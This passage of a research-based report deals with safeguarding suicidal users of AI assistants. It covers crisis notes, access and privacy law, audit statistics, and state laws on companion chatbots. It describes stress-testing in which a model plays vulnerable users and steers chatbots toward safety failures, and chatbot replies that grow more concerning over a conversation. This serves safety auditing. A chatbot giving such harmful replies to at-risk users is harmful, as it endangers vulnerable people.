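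### What the note should hold

VA's flag is a useful starting point because it records more than the patient's risk. According to VA's *Patient Record Flags (PRF) User Guide* (2019), each entry gives the reason for the flag, the date, who approved it, which facility is responsible and when the next review is due. It can also include suggested actions for staff.

A crisis note could be just as short: "4 September. The user wrote about their own suicidal thoughts: 'I can't see the point of going on.' Said they had no plan. Talking to their sister helped. Happy to be asked about it again. Review on 3 December." The date shows how old the information is. Recording that the user was writing about themselves distinguishes them from a worried friend or a novelist. The record of what helped is most likely to be useful in a later conversation, and a bare risk flag omits it.

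A summary can misreport a passing suicidal thought as a plan, so keeping a few of the user's own words with it helps catch that error. Keeping the full conversation would be more accurate, but it would reveal far more to anyone else who read it, and the assistant might repeat a despairing passage to a user who had recovered.

The note should leave out any risk score or level. A "high risk" rating from 4 September may be wrong by October, and a later model might treat it as current. The note should also omit diagnoses the assistant has guessed and private details about other people. It is harder to decide whether to record the method a user had in mind. Recording it would help the assistant recognise a disguised question later, but the assistant might also repeat it in an answer. If an operator keeps this information at all, they should store it in a restricted field that only the safety system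 can use.

VA's software also has separate actions for making a flag inactive because the danger has passed and for marking it as entered in error. An inactive flag stays in the patient's history, where staff can still look it up. An assistant needs the same distinction. If a note wrongly attributes a sister's crisis to the user, the operator should erase it at once instead of leaving it to expire.

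### Who should be able to read it

An older VA guide, quoted in *Managing Risk and Care*, acknowledges that a flag "reveals private patient information to anyone who opens the patient's chart", so a receptionist gets the same warning as a psychiatrist. The operator of an AI assistant could be more selective by keeping the note out of the model's input by default and adding it only when a separate check finds something in the conversation that the note might explain. The model would then not receive the note with the CV request. But the check could miss a weak sign, such as a remark about not sleeping, that a model would pick up only if it had already read the note.

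Human reviewers should see the note only when they are judging a possible emergency, and the operator should log each time a reviewer opens it. Users should be able to see that log, perhaps after a delay so that it doesn't disturb them during a crisis.

Advertisers should get nothing from the note, including categories derived from it. An assistant could reveal a crisis without sending any text, for instance by letting a company target people who have recently been in distress. A promise of privacy may not be enough. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the online therapy company BetterHelp of promising to keep health information private and then sharing users' email addresses and information from their health questionnaires with Facebook and other advertising platforms. BetterHelp agreed in 2023 to pay $7.8 million.

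On a workplace account, the employer is usually the customer, and business versions of AI assistants can let administrators export employees' conversations. An employee who writes about suicide may not think of that. The operator should keep crisis notes out of these exports and never carry them from a personal account into a work account. It should also tell the employee, before they say much more, that the employer may be able to read the chat itself.

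Operators have less control over whether courts see these records. In May 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because they might be evidence in The New York Times' copyright suit. The order applied until that September and covered chats that users had deleted themselves, even though those users had nothing to do with the dispute. In a custody or injury case, the other side may also ask a user to hand over their own chats. US federal courts protect confidential conversations with a psychotherapist, but a general chatbot is not a licensed therapist, so users can't count on that protection. Another argument for short retention is that an operator can't produce a note it deleted before an order arrived.

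### Which laws protect it

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, protects what a veteran tells a VHA clinician about suicidal thoughts. It covers health care providers, health plans, data clearinghouses and the contractors that handle patient data for them. If the veteran types the same words into a consumer chatbot, HIPAA normally doesn't apply, because the company is not acting for any of these organizations. It does apply when a hospital provides the assistant to its patients under a suitable contract.

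Other US rules fill part of the gap. The FTC can act against a company that breaks its own privacy promises, as it did with BetterHelp, but the company largely decides what to promise. Washington State's My Health My Data Act covers mental health information, including inferences, and requires consent to collect more than a service needs. It also gives people a right to have their data deleted, which HIPAA does not, so a chatbot user in Washington may have more power to erase the record of a crisis than a hospital patient. But the act doesn't protect people acting as employees, which leaves out many workplace accounts. California applies its medical confidentiality law to apps that market themselves as mental health services, so a general assistant can avoid the law by not marketing itself that way.

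The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats information about a person's health as a special category of data, whoever holds it. A company may process it only under a specific exception, such as the person's explicit consent. The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that special-category data can include information that reveals a sensitive fact indirectly, so a label that software infers from someone's chats is probably covered. People can ask for a copy of their data, have errors corrected and, with some exceptions, have it erased. The company must also keep the data no longer than its purpose requires, so permanent crisis notes would be very hard to defend.

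These rules create a problem for any safety note that a user cannot switch off, because a company that doesn't rely on consent needs another exception. The GDPR has one for protecting someone's life, but it applies only when that person is physically or legally unable to consent. A user working on a CV three months after a crisis is plainly able to. A company operating in Europe would face less legal risk if, once the immediate danger had passed, it asked the user whether to keep the note.

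## How can escalation be audited?

Escalation can fail at any step between a user's message and a visit from a friend. The software may miss the message, a reviewer may misjudge it, or the alert may arrive too late. An auditor therefore needs figures for each step. The table lists these figures, with invented results for a month in which an assistant has a million conversations.

| What to count | Invented result |
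|---|---|
| Conversations the software checked | 1,000,000 |
| Conversations it flagged | 10,000 |
| Flags a person reviewed | 10,000 |
| Flags that were real crises | 6,000 |
| False alarms | 4,000 |
| Alerts to a trusted contact | 2,000 |
| Time from the user's message to the alert | Half within 40 minutes, slowest 5% over 4 hours |
| What happened to the user afterwards | Known for 600 of the 2,000 |
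| Crises the software missed | Unknown |

The auditor should count people as well as conversations, because one user can set off ten flags. The typical alert time can hide long delays. Half of these alerts arrived within 40 minutes, but 100 contacts waited more than four hours. For false alarms, the auditor should separately count the users who learnt that someone might be told about them and the contacts who got an alert about a person who was not in danger. If the assistant keeps crisis notes, the auditor should also count how often a note changed a reply, and how often a clinician who reads the conversation thinks a note should have changed the reply.

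### Finding the missed cases

The company finds out about false alarms because a reviewer reads each flag. Nobody reads the other 990,000 conversations, so the company's records don't distinguish missed crises from ordinary conversations. Complaints and lawsuits reveal a few missed cases, but these are usually the worst ones and don't show how many others there are.

Clinicians can estimate how many crises the software missed by reading a random sample of unflagged conversations, mixed with flagged ones so that they can't guess what the software decided. Suppose they read 5,000 unflagged conversations and find five crises. That rate of 0.1% implies about 990 missed crises among the 990,000 unflagged conversations. The software's estimated sensitivity is then 6,000/(6,000 + 990), or 86%. With only five cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 320 to 2,300 missed crises, or a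 sensitivity between 95% and 72%. At five minutes per conversation, reading the 5,000 would take one clinician about 12 weeks.

If the clinicians find no crises in the sample, the software may still have missed some. When a share *p* of the unflagged conversations are crises, the chance of finding none in a sample of *n* is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or roughly e^(−*np*). This falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so the upper 95% confidence limit for *p* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For a sample of 5,000, the limit is 0.06%, which means at most 594 missed crises and a sensitivity of at least 91%. For a sample of 600, the limit is 0.5%, and the sensitivity could be as low as 55%.

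In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited a sample of 600 conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI, where several of the researchers work. Clinicians found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six of the conversations, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six. The researchers report an upper limit of 0.5% for missed cases.

That limit is a share of all conversations, and only 1% of them involved a crisis, so a chatbot that missed half of all crises would also have a miss rate of 0.5%. The six crises are a better guide, but success in all six is compatible with a true success rate as low as 54%.

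The 600 came from a set of 20,000 conversations. A language model screened the whole set, and clinicians read the conversations it flagged that Ash's safety classifier had missed. They confirmed that 80 involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Ash's replies had given crisis resources in 77 of the 80, so the product as a whole did well, but the classifier did much worse. If 1% of the 20,000 conversations involved a crisis, there were about 200, and the classifier missed at least 80 of them, or 40%. Because the 1% estimate rests on only six crises in the random sample, the share missed could be as low as a fifth.

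If the classifier misses a user who only needs a helpline number, a good reply can still provide it. But a reply can't make up for the miss when only a flag can start a human review or alert a friend, so an audit of a feature like Trusted Contact should report the classifier's misses separately.

An audit's results also depend on whether it counts people or conversations. In one of Ash's three failures, it calmed a user who wanted to self-harm but gave no crisis resources, though it had given that user resources a week earlier and did so again three days later. Stamatis and colleagues counted this as a failure, which is the safer choice, but an audit that counted people might not.

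An auditor can find more missed cases for the same effort by reading extra conversations that were almost flagged. The final estimate must then give those conversations less weight, because they are overrepresented in the sample. Stamatis and colleagues checked 318 such conversations and found no failures, but no sample can reveal a crisis that the user kept hidden.

Memory makes sampling harder because a question about painkillers may look harmless to a clinician who doesn't know that the user disclosed suicidal thoughts three months earlier. To audit crisis notes, clinicians would have to read several of a user's conversations together. That is much more intrusive than reading one, so the company should ask for consent and start with users who already have a note.

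### Testing with simulated users

Reading real conversations invades people's privacy, and few of them include a crisis. Simulated users avoid both problems. In VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health), an open-source test from the company Spring Health, one language model plays a user and another judges the chatbot's replies. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) compared the judge with clinicians.

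Clinicians wrote ten user profiles that varied in suicide risk and in how openly the user talked about it. Three models role-played each user with each of three chatbots (GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro), producing 90 conversations of up to 20 turns. Raters use a scoring guide to assess whether the chatbot noticed possible risk, asked directly about it, guided the user to human help, was supportive, and respected the limits of an AI. For each criterion that applies, they rate the chatbot's behaviour as good, flawed but unlikely to hurt anyone, or potentially harmful, and a single serious fault is enough for the worst rating.

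Three clinicians, from a group of six, rated each conversation. Bentley and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

Agreement was scored on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.82). GPT-4o, acting as the judge, had an agreement of 0.81 with the clinicians' majority rating (0.75 to 0.87). Both scores are above 0.70, the researchers' minimum for reliable agreement.

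The judge was less reliable at catching potentially harmful ratings, which matter most in an audit. The four models tested as judges caught between 77% and 85% of the clinicians' "potentially harmful" ratings, so an automated audit could miss about one in five. When clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between the best rating and the worst, since one item in the guide can decide between them. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, as do the researchers, and got feedback between rounds, so outside clinicians might agree less.

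The simulated users also didn't reliably follow their profiles. Clinicians' ratings of how open a user was matched the profile only 36.5% of the time. This is a serious weakness because people who reveal little are the hardest to recognise, and the test may include fewer of them than intended.

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) followed chatbots' behaviour turn by turn. Their framework, SIM-VAIL, combines five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six aims, such as getting reassurance or permission to do something risky, to create 30 simulated users. Each user talked to each of nine chatbots three times, making 810 conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users, with instructions to stay in character while steering the chatbot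 towards a safety failure. It stopped when it judged that it had succeeded, or after ten turns. A judge model scored each exchange from 1 to 10 for concerning behaviour.

Scores rose as the conversations continued, fastest with users who had mania or psychosis. Some conversations stayed safe throughout. In others the score climbed gradually, jumped early and stayed high, or rose and then fell again. The judge saw each exchange on its own, so it was not simply reacting to a longer history. But the simulated users were trying to cause a failure, and their persistence probably caused some of the rise. The researchers took the user's message just before the first seriously concerning reply and rewrote it to be calmer. The chatbot's reply then became much less concerning.

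The researchers also replaced that first concerning reply with a safer one. This lowered the scores of the chatbot's next five replies by about 0.4 points, a small but lasting improvement. Auditors should therefore record the turn at which a conversation first goes wrong and include the later parts of long conversations in their samples.

To validate the judge, 27 doctors rated 375 exchanges. Their scores had a correlation of 0.49 with the judge's and only 0.41 with one another's. The judge therefore agreed with the doctors about as well as they agreed with each other, but that is a low standard if doctors often disagree. The clinicians in the VERA-MH study seem to have agreed more, although the two statistics are not directly comparable. This may be because they had training and a detailed scoring guide. A company should give its reviewers the same kind of training and guide, and have two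 people read any case that could lead to an alert.

### What simulated users cannot show

A simulated user can't call a helpline, stop confiding in the assistant or die, so tests with simulated users can't show whether an alert to a friend helped or whether a false alarm made someone less open. They also can't provide a realistic positive predictive value, because the researchers choose how many of the users are in crisis.

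Weilnhammer and colleagues also accessed the chatbots through developer interfaces, without the memory and safety features of the finished products, so their results don't show how well ChatGPT's safety summaries or Trusted Contact work.

Simulated users are becoming more realistic. *SimAI* (2026) describes simulated patients built on a network of thoughts, emotions, behaviours and physical sensations. Thirty mental health professionals and trainees interviewed them and rated their conversations as more authentic than those of the alternatives. More realistic patients should improve tests of whether an assistant recognises risk, but they can't provide data on what happens to real people.

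Auditors can test the alerts by opening accounts on the live product, naming colleagues as the contacts and acting out scripted crises, much as the Youth AI Safety Institute did with ChatGPT's parental alerts. If 90 of 100 scripts led to an alert, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would be 82% to 95%. The company's reviewers should not know which cases are tests. Auditors should keep the number of tests small, because each one takes time that a reviewer could spend on a real emergency.

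### Designs from health care

Vanderbilt ran VSAIL silently before any clinician saw its scores, and an AI company could do the same with a new crisis detector. For a month, the detector would check live conversations without triggering anything, while clinicians read a sample of what it flagged and what it didn't. But the detector may find someone in danger during the test. Vanderbilt's patients were at least in the care of clinicians, whereas a chatbot user may have told nobody else. The company should therefore keep its existing safeguards running and let the clinicians act on an emergency, even if that slightly distorts the results.

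Once the detector is live, the company could randomise users between two forms of a prompt, as Vanderbilt did with its pop-up and icon. One group could see a notice that their contact may get an alert, and the other could see the same notice with a draft message to send to the contact first. The company would compare how many users in each group write to their contact, keep talking to the assistant or remove the contact. It would need about 1,530 users in each group to detect a rise from 40% to 45% in the share who write, with 80% power at the 5% significance level.

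A trial that measured deaths would have to be far larger. It would need about 535,000 people in each group to detect a 20% drop from the first-month suicide rate among callers to the veterans' crisis line (about 66 per 100,000), and more if chatbot users are at lower risk. Few health systems could find that many people in crisis. ChatGPT may have more than a million users in crisis every week, but OpenAI doesn't know which of them die.

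Phased introduction suits a feature that the company wants everyone to have eventually. The company switches the feature on in one region after another and compares those regions with the ones still waiting. This comparison accounts for events that affect every region at once, such as a new model or a widely reported death. The order has to be random, because if the company started where it expected the best results, the comparison would probably favor the feature.

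Hospitals also review individual deaths and near misses. A clinician, an engineer and someone from outside the company would do the same for an assistant, reconstructing what the user wrote, what each part of the system did and when. A near miss might be a flag that a reviewer dismissed shortly before the user survived an attempt. Such reviews can show why the system failed in a particular case, but not how often it fails. The company also won't hear of every death. Sophie Rottenberg's mother didn't learn about her daughter's ChatGPT conversations until months after Sophie died.

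### Linking chats to health outcomes

To find out which users later died or went to hospital, researchers would have to match accounts with medical and death records. An account may have an email address but no legal name or date of birth, so some matches would fail and others would be wrong. Matching also creates a new privacy risk, because a hospital could learn what a patient told a chatbot, or an AI company could learn that a user had been admitted to a psychiatric ward. Researchers would need to keep the linked data for a year or more, which conflicts with deleting crisis notes early.

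Consent is also difficult. People who agree when they sign up may not have read the terms, someone in the middle of a crisis is in no state to decide, and if the company waits until later, it can't ask those who have died. People who agree may also differ from those who refuse, as Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge of their sample of volunteers. If people who fear forced treatment refuse more often, a study of alerts would underestimate the harm from forced treatment.

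Outcomes are still worth measuring despite these serious obstacles. The company could ask adults for consent when they are well, and send an independent research body only a code for each person, the date and the step it took. The research body, supervised by an ethics board, would collect the identifying details separately, match the records and publish only totals. A health system that offers its patients an assistant could try this first, since it already holds their medical records.

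A cheaper option is to ask the user and the contact, a day or two after an alert, whether they managed to talk. Many won't answer, including some people who have recovered and some who have died, so the company should publish the response rate along with the answers.

### What the law requires

By September 2026, twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots. New York's, California's and Hawaii's were in effect, and the other nine were due to take effect in 2027, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). All twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI, detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and refer users who express them to crisis services. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require a procedure for escalating repeated or severe signs. Oregon's procedure must draw on clinical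 best practice when a user still expresses suicidal thoughts after getting a referral.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It bars companies from operating a companion chatbot unless they have a crisis protocol and publish details of it. Eichen and Leong (2026) write in *Adam's Law* that the law's broad definition of a companion chatbot probably covers some general-purpose assistants.

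From July 2027, companies must report every year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. Each report must give the number of crisis referral notices the company issued in the previous calendar year and describe its protocols for responding to suicidal thoughts and preventing harmful replies about suicide. The office will publish data from the reports. Washington and Oregon instead require companies to publish annual reports about their protocols on their own websites, according to Morgan Lewis (2026).

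California has since added Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, which covers children. Most of it applies from July 2027. Under the text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), when a child is in credible and imminent danger, the company must either notify a linked parent, unless that could put the child at risk of serious harm, or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that companies will have to alert parents to a threat of self-harm, but the law lets them offer the crisis line instead.

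Adam's Law also requires companies to turn off memory between conversations for children by default, but it exempts information needed to keep the child safe, so companies may still be able to keep crisis notes. If a company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its assistant, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years. It must also give outsiders a way to report incidents. Both rules would help anyone reviewing a death or near miss.

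### Would the reports reveal a failing system?

California's annual count would not. Suppose two companies each have 100,000 users in crisis in a year and issue one notice for each flag:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Crises detected | 90,000 | 50,000 |
| Crises missed | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| False alarms | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Notices reported to the state | 100,000 | 100,000 |

Company B misses half the crises and half of its flags are false alarms, but it reports the same count as Company A. Changes in the count over time are just as hard to interpret. If a fault halved the number of crises a detector caught, the count would fall, and readers might think fewer users were in distress. A company could also raise its count by showing a helpline to every user.

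The law requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", which a regulator might read as a duty to test the detector. But the law also limits the report to the listed items, so a company could only publish an estimate of missed cases elsewhere.

According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), the July 2025 draft went further. It would have required companies to count how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject itself, and to undergo regular independent audits with a public summary. The count of detections would have had the same flaw as the count of notices, so losing the audits mattered more.

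Adam's Law brings back independent audits, but only for services that allow children. The auditors must assess whether the company's controls comply with the law, which is different from measuring how many crises the controls miss. A company could have complete written procedures and a poor detector. The attorney general can obtain an audit report only for cause and must keep it confidential. GovBuddy's summary mentions an annual public report on the audits, starting in 2028, but this may be left over from an earlier version of the bill. That version, described in the California Legislature's *SB 1119 (Padilla)*, also gave researchers access to anonymised audit data.

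California could make its annual reports much more useful by adding the number of users, the share of flags that were false alarms, the time from message to alert, and an estimate of missed crises from a random sample. In the example, if each company had a million conversations and one crisis per user, a sample of 5,000 unflagged conversations would be enough to tell the two companies apart. Clinicians would expect to find about 56 missed crises at Company A and 278 at Company B.
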